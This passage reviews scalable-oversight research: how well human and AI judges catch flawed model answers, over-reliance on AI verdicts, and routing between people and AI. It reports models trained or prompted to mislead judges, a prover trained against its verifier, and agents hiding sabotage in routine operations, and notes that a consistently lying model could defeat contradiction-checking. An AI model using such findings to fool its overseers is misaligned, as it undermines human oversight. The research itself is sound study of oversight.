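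*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead studied training on human approval, and it used human judges. They had about 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer, and they accepted incorrect answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF, by 24.1% on the QuALITY reading test and 18.3% on programming problems. These figures are now in doubt because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported major bugs in the study's code that had made the training unrealistic. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

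### The agent score difference

One way to measure that incentive is to compare the reward a model would receive for a true answer with the reward it would receive for a false one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the agent score difference. For each question, they run an oversight method once with a model that argues for the true answer and once with a model that argues for a false one. After each run, the judge gives a probability that the answer the model defended is correct. If *t* is this probability for the true answer and *f* is the probability for the false one,

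agent score difference = log(*t*) − log(*f*)

If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer and 0.6 to the false one, the difference between the natural log probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A difference of 0 means a model gains nothing by being truthful.

Judges' accuracy can hide this. When the researchers let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge that believed whatever the model argued would be right just as often while providing no oversight. The agent score difference would be 0, since the judge would believe a false answer just as readily.

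In practice, the researchers use a version without logarithms, which avoids infinite values when a judge gives a probability of 0. Their definition simplifies to 2 × (*t* − *f*). For yes-or-no verdicts, *t* is the share of sound answers that judges accept and *f* is the share of flawed answers they accept. In the earlier example, this gives 0.4 for the unassisted judges, 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Like accuracy on a balanced set, this version does not reflect the fall in group B's d′.

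The researchers tried the measure on 100 grade-school problems, with wrong answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge was a small language model, GPT-4o mini. The average scores were as follows:

| What the judge received | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| No argument | 1.235 |
| An argument from one model | 1.229 |
| A conversation with one model | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| A debate between two models | 1.366 to 1.423 |

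The incentive to be truthful was almost unchanged when the judge received a single argument, but most of it disappeared when the judge could talk with the model that made the argument. The researchers conclude that asking questions made this judge easier to manipulate. People might react differently, and the researchers describe their experiment as small and demonstrative.

The models in this test argued for false answers because they were prompted to. Unlike OpenAI's sneaky prover, which was trained against its verifier, none had been trained against the judge, so a model trained to deceive might reduce the difference further. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying works very well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose looking at an oversight method's worst scores too, since a single piece of insecure code that gets past the judge could cause serious harm.

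## Judges who expect the model to be right

In most of the experiments described so far, judges knew that their task was to find fault. After months of using a model, an overseer may instead expect its next answer to be right too. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and two overlapping groups of colleagues have studied this problem. They built a collection of sound and flawed answers on specialist subjects, in which experts had located the errors. They also ran two experiments with judges who knew that the model was usually right. The extra help they tested did not clearly improve overall accuracy in either experiment.

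### Errors that experts have located

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers to difficult questions. It argues that most earlier oversight research tested only whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether judges who reject a flawed answer have found what is wrong with it.

| Dataset | Subject | Where the flaws came from | Material rated reliable |
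|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 planted them and the researchers revised them | 95 sound and 95 flawed solutions |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted them and experts revised most of them | 191 sound and 191 flawed solutions |
| Python650 | Competition programming | GPT-4 planted them and tests confirmed them | 316 sound and 317 flawed programs |
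| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | Natural flaws in GPT-4's answers | 62 sound and 160 flawed answers |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made them while arguing for an assigned answer | 372 arguments |

Lojban is a constructed language from 1987. Very few people know it, so it is useful for testing judges who cannot rely on their own knowledge.

The flaws in CELS fall between planted and natural. The researchers told the models which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time, but they did not tell the models what mistakes to make. Two experts then reviewed every sentence, or three for the legal questions. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two of them objected and as correct if none did. The researchers did not score sentences that only one expert objected to.

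For GPQA Diamond Plus, the researchers hired 20 experts, 17 of whom had a PhD in a relevant field. The experts checked or rewrote the sound solutions and revised 165 of GPT-4's 198 flawed drafts. They aimed to write errors that would deceive a non-expert who had time to search the internet, but whose first wrong step other experts would agree on. For Python650, the researchers deliberately kept programs whose bugs GPT-4 had missed.

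The medical answers were the hardest to label. Two clinicians reviewed each of GPT-4's answers without seeing the answer key and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither chose the answer in the key, and the researchers set these questions aside as unreliable. No clinician agreed with the key more than 59% of the time.

One pair from Modified TheoremQA asks whether the rational numbers form a group under the operation *a* ∗ *b* = *a* + *b* + 3. A group's operation must be associative, which means that (*a* ∗ *b*) ∗ *c* always equals *a* ∗ (*b* ∗ *c*). Here both sides equal *a* + *b* + *c* + 6, and the numbers do form a group. The flawed solution makes one mistake. It writes the right side as *a* + (*b* ∗ *c*), which leaves out a 3, and so concludes that the operation is not associative and the numbers do not form a group.

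The sound solution, as published, also contains a slip. The line on associativity ends with *a* ∗ (*b* + *c*) instead of *a* ∗ (*b* ∗ *c*). A strict judge might reject the solution for this, which would be scored as a false alarm.

### How well models found the errors

Recchia and colleagues asked five models to classify each solution as correct or flawed and to identify any errors. Another model then compared these errors with the experts' record. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the two strongest models in most of the tests, had the following scores:

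| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed solutions with the error correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 95.8% | 44.5% | 61.8% |
| Modified TheoremQA | 98.9% | 23.2% | 74.7% |
| Adversarial MedQA | 78.1% | 0% | 66.2% |
| Python650 | 97.8% | 3.5% | not measured |

In science and mathematics, o3-mini flagged nearly all the flawed solutions but also rejected many sound ones. On GPQA Diamond Plus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught the same share of the flawed solutions as o3-mini but rejected 62.3% of the sound ones. On the medical questions, o3-mini accepted every sound answer but missed more than a fifth of the flawed ones. This may be because natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones, or because the datasets differ in subject and in how the researchers selected the questions.

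Models often flagged a solution as flawed without identifying the recorded error, partly because models and experts can differ on where an argument first goes wrong. When the researchers showed a model both solutions and told it which one was flawed, it picked the same first error as the experts in only 73.8% of the GPQA pairs, compared with 92.6% of the TheoremQA pairs.

Bad reasoning was especially hard to find when it led to the right verdict. Python650 includes written arguments about whether each program works, and some reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model identified the recorded problem in 23.6% of these flawed arguments. A second human programmer identified it in 26.4%, which suggests that experts disagree about what is wrong with them. A critic can similarly mislead a judge by correctly warning that an answer is flawed but pointing to the wrong problem.

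On the medical questions, a single clinician detected 44.4% of the flawed answers and had a false-alarm rate of 8.1%. People still did better than the models on Lojban, where one expert classified 92.3% of the sentences correctly and the best model 83.7%. In a later version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added newer models, including Claude Opus 4, which did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on whole solutions. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current critics.

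### Questioning a usually reliable model

*Confirmation bias* describes the two experiments with judges. Both used similar subjects, but the wrong answers were the model's own rather than planted flaws. The researchers could identify them because they had an answer key.

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform. Each participant answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The researchers had already tested GPT-3.5 on the questions and chose three it got right and one it got wrong.

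Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then questioned GPT-3.5, without access to the internet, and revised their probabilities. The instructions explained that the assistant was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to test it, such as resetting the conversation and rephrasing the question. Before the conversation, half the participants also read an argument by GPT-3.5 for each of the two answers. The median time was about seven minutes per question.

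| | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants before using the model | 55% | 51% to 58% |
| After conversation alone | 69% | 65% to 73% |
| After both arguments and conversation | 73% | 69% to 77% |
| All participants after conversation | 71% | 68% to 74% |
| GPT-3.5's direct answers | 75% | set by the researchers |

Participants became much more accurate, but would have done even better by always adopting GPT-3.5's direct answers. A possible bonus of £6 for good questioning strategies made no significant difference.

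The paper charts accuracy separately for questions the model had answered correctly and incorrectly. It reports that participants ended up with the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5 had been wrong. This is 37.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 44%. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model had been right.

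In the terms of a planted-flaw trial, these judges had a detection rate of 37.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, judges with this sensitivity can reach only about 75% accuracy, even with the best possible threshold for disagreeing with the model. Always deferring to the model also gives 75% accuracy, so these judges had almost no chance of doing better than that.

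Some of the 72 successes did not involve catching an error. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong when the researchers asked it earlier. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, had pressed the wrong option, already knew the answer or had broken the rules by looking it up. In the remaining 40, which were only 21% of the cases where the model had been wrong, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both.

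Looking for contradictions is also a fragile strategy. It works when a model has no stable answer and responds differently each time, but it would fail against a model that is consistently mistaken or that deliberately keeps its false answers consistent.

### Why the total barely moved

In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others on questions where GPT-3.5 had been wrong (*p* < 0.001). Yet the researchers found no significant improvement in overall accuracy. Both results can be true because the wrong answers make up only a quarter of the total:

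overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy where the model is right + 0.25 × accuracy where it is wrong

For example, an improvement of 16 percentage points where the model is wrong raises the total by 4 points if nothing else changes. A loss of just over 5 points where the model is right would cancel that gain.

Such a loss is a real danger because the arguments seem to have made people less willing to follow the model in general. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards GPT-3.5's direct answer. Someone who began at 50% and moved by the average amount would have ended at about 83% after conversation alone, but at about 74% after conversation plus both arguments. The researchers found no sign that the arguments reduced this movement more for wrong answers than for right ones. The arguments may therefore have worked mainly by making judges more willing to disagree with the model,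 rather than by helping them see which answers were wrong.

The researchers did not find a corresponding loss of accuracy where the model was right. They cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues that did, using weak language models as judges. Presenting both sides helped these judges when the stronger model was wrong but hurt them when it was right, and gave no consistent advantage overall.

Study 1 was also too small to rule out a useful overall gain. The two groups' final scores differed by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 10 points if the judgments are treated as independent. The planned test was even less sensitive because it compared the groups' improvement, not just their final scores. The study therefore doesn't establish whether there was an overall benefit.

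Because missed errors can do more harm than false alarms, showing both arguments might be worthwhile even without an overall gain. But participants who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, as measured by the standard Brier score. The researchers suggest that the other group scored better because it mostly trusted the model, which was a good policy when the model was right 75% of the time.

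### Twenty minutes of research

In Study 2, the researchers gave people more time and let them check the model's claims independently. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task carefully. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, 12 on each of four subjects (contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation). For each question, they first gave a probability and then read a full answer by GPT-4, which the instructions described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right for 36 of the 48 questions.

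Participants then searched the internet for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They recorded their screens and could not use other AI systems. The control group had only GPT-4's answer. The other group also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 chose the option with the word *klaku*, and its first suggestion was to look up exactly what *klaku* means.

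The control group averaged 74% accuracy, and the group with the research questions averaged 73%. If the groups were the same size, the reported standard deviations give 95% confidence intervals of about 73% to 75% and 71% to 75%. The interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 points worse with the questions to 1 point better. The researchers designed the study to detect an improvement of about 8 points, and the result makes a gain that large very unlikely on these questions. This null result is therefore much more conclusive than the one in Study 1, although it depends on only 12 wrong answers.

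The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly on those 12 questions, though the paper again shows the accuracies only in a chart, without the figures. It does report that the research questions made people's confidence move less towards GPT-4's answer when that answer was right. When it was wrong, both groups moved towards it by the same amount.

The quality of the questions may be part of the reason. Experts reviewed the questions about the 12 wrong answers and judged that only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was about half. Every set contained at least one useful question, but participants had to recognise it and could waste much of their 20 minutes on the others.

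Motivation may have mattered too. The researchers ran the study in two waves. In the first, with 67 people, the research questions significantly reduced accuracy (72% against 74%). In the second, with 39 people, they paid $15 for each correct answer and let participants stop once further searching seemed pointless. The disadvantage disappeared, but the second wave was small and several things changed at once, so the cause is unclear.

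Ten other people did the same task without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as people who saw the answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 in the control group. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. People who see the same advice and mostly follow it tend to get similar scores, so GPT-4's answers may have helped weaker researchers and held back stronger ones. This is only a possibility, because there were just ten people and they were not part of the random assignment.

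### Confidence that grew after checking

The paper's title comes from another result of Study 2. After researching online, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when they had money at stake. The researchers suggest that the cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer may contain many true statements, and participants may have grown more confident each time they confirmed one.

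Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. If someone searches for an error in a usually reliable source and finds none, the answer is more likely to be right. But a judge who weighed the evidence correctly would also find some of the errors and lose confidence in those answers. On the log-odds scale that the researchers used, such a judge's confidence should fall on average over many wrong answers. The participants' confidence rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to what they found.

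This does not prove that their expectations caused the mistake. Ordinary web pages may also mislead people on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. One could check whether the ten people without GPT-4's answers tended to reach the same wrong conclusions on those 12 questions. If they did, the difficulty of the questions would explain the mistake better than the judges' trust in the model.

The studies could not measure the effect of judges' expectations because every participant received the same description of the model's reliability. Researchers could measure it by showing all judges the same answers and critiques but telling a random half that the model is usually right and the other half that it often makes mistakes.

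Recchia and colleagues came close to this by accident when they built the medical dataset. At first, they did not tell the clinicians that they had chosen questions that were difficult for GPT-4. For the last 170 questions, they told them that it got only about 20% right according to the answer key. One clinician, who reviewed all 319 questions, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the key more often (58%, up from 46%). The nine clinicians who shared the second review agreed with GPT-4 about 54% of the time both before and after.

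The first clinician changed as one would expect if a warning makes people check more carefully. But the clinician also had more practice by then, the later questions may have been different, and the statistical evidence is weak (*p* = 0.037 and 0.034). Even after the warning, both sets of reviewers agreed more than half the time with a model they knew was usually wrong, so doubting the model in general evidently wasn't enough for them to identify which answers to reject.

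Hiding the model's answer might not remove the problem, because judges may guess it. The researchers give the example of a judge deciding whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human values. The judge knows what the model will claim and may already be inclined to believe it, perhaps because the model has been reliable on other subjects or because the judge's employer hopes for a favourable result.

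Planted-flaw trials usually make judges watch for errors, so the same judges may catch fewer when they review the output of a model they trust.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

These results look very different from those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants scored about ten points higher with a chat assistant than the assistant did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that questioning strategies, such as asking for specific facts or cross-examining the assistant, had helped their participants. *Confirmation bias* gave its participants the same advice, but they did not have the same success.

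They then reanalysed the earlier experiment, using data that Bowman and his co-authors supplied. On the MMLU exam questions, longer conversations went with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was not. In a second dataset from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The reanalysis suggests a simpler explanation for the gain, which is that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

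A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and defers to the model on the rest, where the model is right with probability *m*. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *m*

Unassisted participants scored 57.2% on MMLU. If they guessed among four options whenever they did not know the answer, they knew about 43% of the answers. The assistant alone scored 65.6%. If it did equally well on the questions that participants did not know, deferring to it on only those questions would give them about 80%. Participants with the assistant scored 75.4%. The same calculation for the QuALITY reading test gives about 77%, compared with an actual score of 76.8%. Selective deference could therefore account for the whole gain on both tests, without any skill at judging the assistant's arguments.

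That does not show that participants used it. People tend to ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if each extra message helped. The researchers also found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY, where the gain was just as large. They acknowledge that their explanation for MMLU does not account for that result, and that people may have brought different skills to the reading test. The reanalysis offers a plausible alternative to successful cross-examination but does not rule out that cross-examination worked.

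If selective deference does explain the gain, the gain should shrink as models improve. Subtracting the model's own accuracy from the formula leaves

gain over the model alone = *k* × (1 − *m*)

The gain from adding a person is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, which is about 15 points for MMLU. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same people would add only about 2 points, and less if the model's remaining errors were concentrated on questions that people don't know either. A person who is sometimes wrongly confident could even make the combined result worse.

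People in Study 1 could add little to the model's answers. Their initial accuracy on the two-option questions was 55%, which implies that they knew about 10% of the answers. If they had recognised which answers they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, they would have reached 77% or 78%, but they reached only 71%. They must therefore have often overruled the model when they did not know better.

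*Confirmation bias* also cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems, which found a similar pattern in other settings. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Researchers can test whether a method of oversight improves people's checking by asking judges for an answer before giving them any help, as they did in both of these studies, and then looking separately at the questions on which a judge was only guessing. If help lets judges reject the model's wrong answers on those questions while still accepting its right ones, the improvement cannot come from what the judges already knew.

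## Help with fact-checking: showing evidence or giving a verdict

In both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, the judges could see or ask for the model's answer, and they tended to move towards it. An AI assistant could instead show only the evidence it has found, such as quotations from web pages. Judges would then have to draw their own conclusions, which might make them less likely to repeat the assistant's mistakes.

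### Critiques that quote Wikipedia

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) combined the two kinds of help by giving judges critiques that quoted evidence. All 32 judges had at least an undergraduate degree in a climate-related field. They rated short AI-written answers about climate change on eight scales, four for presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and four for content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and the treatment of scientific uncertainty). After giving a low rating, they had to select the problem from a list.

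GPT-4 prepared the help by naming a Wikipedia article, choosing the paragraphs most relevant to the answer's main claims, and writing a one-sentence objection for each scale unless it fully agreed with the answer. Objections about content had to quote from the paragraphs word for word.

A genuine quotation can still support a poor objection. A user asked how much cows contribute to climate change, and one answer attributed about 5.5% of human-caused emissions to cattle and other livestock. GPT-4 objected that the answer did not mention ways to reduce these emissions, which the user had not asked about, and quoted Wikipedia on eating less meat and dairy.

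To find out whether the critiques led judges to real problems, the researchers wrote 30 questions and answers, each with one planted flaw from their list. The list has 30 kinds of problem, not counting "other", so they apparently wrote one example of each. Three judges assessed each example with help, and three without:

| Planted flaws found by | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three judges | 25 (83%) | 28 (93%) |
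| A majority | 18 (60%) | 23 (77%) |
| All three | 10 (33%) | 13 (43%) |

The average judge improved less than the majority did. Each column adds up to the total number of correct detections, because a flaw that two judges found appears in two rows and one that all three found appears in three. The total rose from 53 out of 90 (59%) without help to 64 out of 90 (71%) with it, and these percentages are the average detection rates.

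The majority result depends on a difference of only five flaws. Even if the assisted majority found every flaw that the unassisted majority found, plus five more, a standard test for paired results would give *p* = 0.06. Every example contained a flaw, so the experiment also could not measure the false-alarm rate.

The study provides fairly little evidence about fact-checking in particular. Half the problems on the list concern presentation, including spelling and punctuation, and only five concern accuracy. One of these five was reliance on anecdotal evidence, which no judge identified. The judges rated the answer with this problem low for accuracy, but they ticked "incorrect" instead of "anecdotal", so the researchers counted it as a miss.

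### Judges who had seen critiques before

Bulian and colleagues also asked whether help has a lasting effect. They compared three groups of judges who rated GPT-4's answers to 300 questions. One group had never seen AI critiques, another had seen them in earlier studies but had none this time, and the third had critiques for these answers. The average ratings out of 5 were as follows:

| | Accuracy | Completeness |
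|---|---|---|
| Never had critiques | 4.49 | 4.32 |
| Had critiques in the past | 3.86 | 3.30 |
| Had critiques now | 3.67 | 2.61 |

Judges who had previously used critiques also reported more problems than those who never had, though fewer than those who currently had critiques. The researchers concluded that judges learn from critiques and still do better when they no longer have them. This carry-over would bias a trial in which the same people work with and without help.

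The evidence for learning is weaker than the evidence for detection, because these answers had natural flaws and no answer key. The judges may have learned to recognise real problems or only become stricter. They also had more practice at the task than judges who had never seen critiques.

A further experiment makes the second possibility more plausible. When GPT-4 itself acted as the judge, its average accuracy rating for the same model's answers was 4.95 without critiques and 4.13 with them. Its average completeness rating fell from 4.59 to 2.97. The prompt for the critiques asked for disagreement, and a judge that reads objections from eight such requests may lower its ratings whether or not the objections are good. Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques may sometimes have convinced judges of problems that did not exist.

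### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the evidence from the verdict. They used natural errors. Their 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the answer key.

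The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts in five steps. It divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if all its claims are. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict among the rest. The model's confidence was the share of these remaining outputs that gave that verdict, which could range from 50% to 100%.

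This AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could do their own research but had no AI help, were right about 75.1%. Taking the majority verdict of several people on each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%.

People could still improve the result if they judged only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, a method called confidence-based routing. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human verdict for the other 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total. On these 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 89.3%.

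If *r* is the share of items sent to people, *h* is people's accuracy on those items and *a* is the AI's accuracy on them, then

gain over the AI alone = *r* × (*h* − *a*)

Here the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Routing helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items they receive. The AI's uncertainty doesn't guarantee this, because the same items may be just as hard for people. In this study, people also did worse than usual on the sentences the AI was unsure about, but the AI's accuracy fell much further.

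The gain is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose a threshold that gave close to the best result on these same sentences and had no separate set to test it on. The exact threshold was not crucial, though, since a range of thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone.

### Evidence without a verdict

The study then looked for kinds of help that would make people more accurate on the 280 doubtful sentences. This was a hard test, because the assistant was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was helping. The researchers divided participants into ten groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two complete outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

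In one sample output, the AI checked whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. Its evidence included one quotation that adults need 40 mg a day and another that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. In its reasoning, it concluded from these figures that strawberries are a good source, and it gave the verdict "Accurate" with 95% confidence. Judges who saw only the evidence had to compare the two numbers themselves.

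The table gives the average accuracy of individual judges on the 280 sentences. The last two columns split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right or wrong.

| What judges saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
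| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The 45% figure follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong, so the losses cancelled most of the gains in the overall average. Evidence alone raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

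Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may often have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The selection of quotations also seems to have mattered, because the search results alone made no clear difference. Judges apparently benefited from the AI finding relevant passages but did better without its interpretation of them.

The harm from wrong verdicts is the best-supported part of this result. On sentences that the AI got wrong, judges were significantly less accurate when they saw the reasoning and verdicts than when they had no help (*p* < 0.001), which is clear evidence of over-reliance. Their accuracy was also significantly lower when they saw an overall verdict with a confidence score (*p* = 0.042). A verdict with neither reasoning nor a confidence score also seemed to lower accuracy, but not significantly.

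The study shows more convincingly that verdicts can mislead people than that evidence alone makes them more accurate overall. The improvement from evidence alone over no help had a *p*-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine such comparisons, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between evidence alone (73.3%) and evidence with reasoning and verdicts (69.8%) was not significant.

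Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. The researchers told judges in several places that the AI could be wrong and described its verdicts as predictions. In another experiment, they doubled judges' pay for the session if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Judges who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted judges on the sentences the AI got wrong. With the bonus, the advantage of evidence was smaller (72.4% against 68.9%) and no longer significant.

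Showing judges two AI outputs with opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but did not help when the AI was right. Judges may have ignored the outputs, which together were twice as long as any other kind of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

### Help that practice made unnecessary

The researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to collect enough judgments for majority verdicts. These verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining them with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people judged the doubtful sentences.

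Some of that 2-point difference may have come from practice rather than evidence. The unassisted judgments came from the first experiment, and people from the earlier experiments could take part in the repeat. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may help explain the high accuracy.

A later experiment supports this explanation. People from the same pool, now more experienced, were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without any help, up from 75.1%. Routing with these unassisted judges reached 90.3% accuracy. Evidence no longer improved people's accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the complete output, with verdicts and confidence, significantly reduced it.

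These judges' task had an answer key, so their improvement meant they had become more accurate, not just more critical like the climate raters. A developer who tests help only on newcomers may therefore adopt a kind that is useless or harmful to the experienced people who will do most of the work.

### The AI-alone baseline

Even with help, people in this study did worse than the AI when they judged all the sentences themselves. People and the AI together did better than the AI alone only because people left most of the sentences to it. Comparing assisted with unassisted people would have shown that some kinds of help were useful, but not that people added anything to the AI's judgment.

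In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing and help on a wider range of problems. More than 420 people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, long-text reading and deception detection. The errors occurred naturally and were identified using the existing answer keys. Because people answered questions instead of looking for flaws in finished answers, the study is less like a planted-flaw trial than the other two.

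The researchers left out one of the nine tests because the model was almost perfect on it. On 952 questions not used to set the routing rules, people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model, or about four questions. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small.

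They also tested help on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The results on 122 of these questions look quite different from those on Jain and colleagues' doubtful sentences:

| | People without help | People with help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 doubtful sentences, with evidence | 67.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
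| 122 doubtful questions, with two AI answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |

Help improved people's accuracy by about 10 points on the questions and 6 points on the sentences. But on the questions, assisted people scored only 0.6 points above the AI alone, which is less than one question out of 122. Someone who always copied GPT-5-mini's answer, and so corrected no errors, would have scored 37.7%, which is 9.3 points higher than people without help.

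The results suggest that people often copied the AI's answers. Help raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly (*p* = 0.006), but by only 5.3 points on those it answered incorrectly (*p* = 0.213). The AI answered only 38% of the questions correctly, but those questions account for about two thirds of the total gain. The researchers also noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

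On the sentences, people without help were more accurate than the AI, so copying it would have made them less accurate. Any improvement there had to come from something other than agreeing with its verdicts. To interpret a gain from assistance, researchers therefore need to know how unassisted people and the AI alone score on the same items.

Low confidence was a poor reason to send these questions to people, because GPT-5-mini was right only 37.7% of the time but unassisted people were right even less often. In the routing formula, *h* − *a* is about −9 points, so sending all these questions to unassisted people would lower overall accuracy. The better routing rules avoided this by leaving 93% to 99% of all questions to the AI.

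### How much routing could gain

A perfect router would choose the person's answer whenever the person was right and the AI was wrong. This happened on 8.9% of the questions in Xu and colleagues' study, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual gain was only 0.4 points.

The main obstacle was that GPT-5-mini's confidence did not reliably show which answers were wrong. On the questions about deception, its wrong answers were about as likely as its right ones to have high confidence. Yet in records of AI agents that might be sabotaging their work, people and the AI noticed different things. People noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations.

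The researchers also had the AI divide questions into smaller parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This worked well for questions with independent parts, but failed for questions about deception. The AI made subtasks about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, followed this with a larger study of 3,957 items, again with natural errors. The items included possible deception by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and used the majority answer from three people for each item. Unassisted people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%.

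Because the two scores were close, people had more to contribute than in the earlier study. They were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. For each, they took the routing rule that did best on the test items, a choice that favours routing. On average, that rule still scored 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

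Help also reduced the number of errors people could correct. When judges saw an AI's top three answers, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet had answered incorrectly, and rose by 7.3 points on items it had answered correctly. With this help, even perfect routing could have reached only about 72% accuracy. An early division of the task into subtasks, mostly with the AI's answers already filled in, produced a similar pattern.

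Shi and colleagues tried to prevent over-reliance by showing the three answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence, but this was not enough. On one of the deception tests, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another suggestion was correct, judges who picked a suggestion chose the correct one only 11% of the time. Since they did not know which answer the AI preferred, its explanation may have made the wrong answer more convincing.

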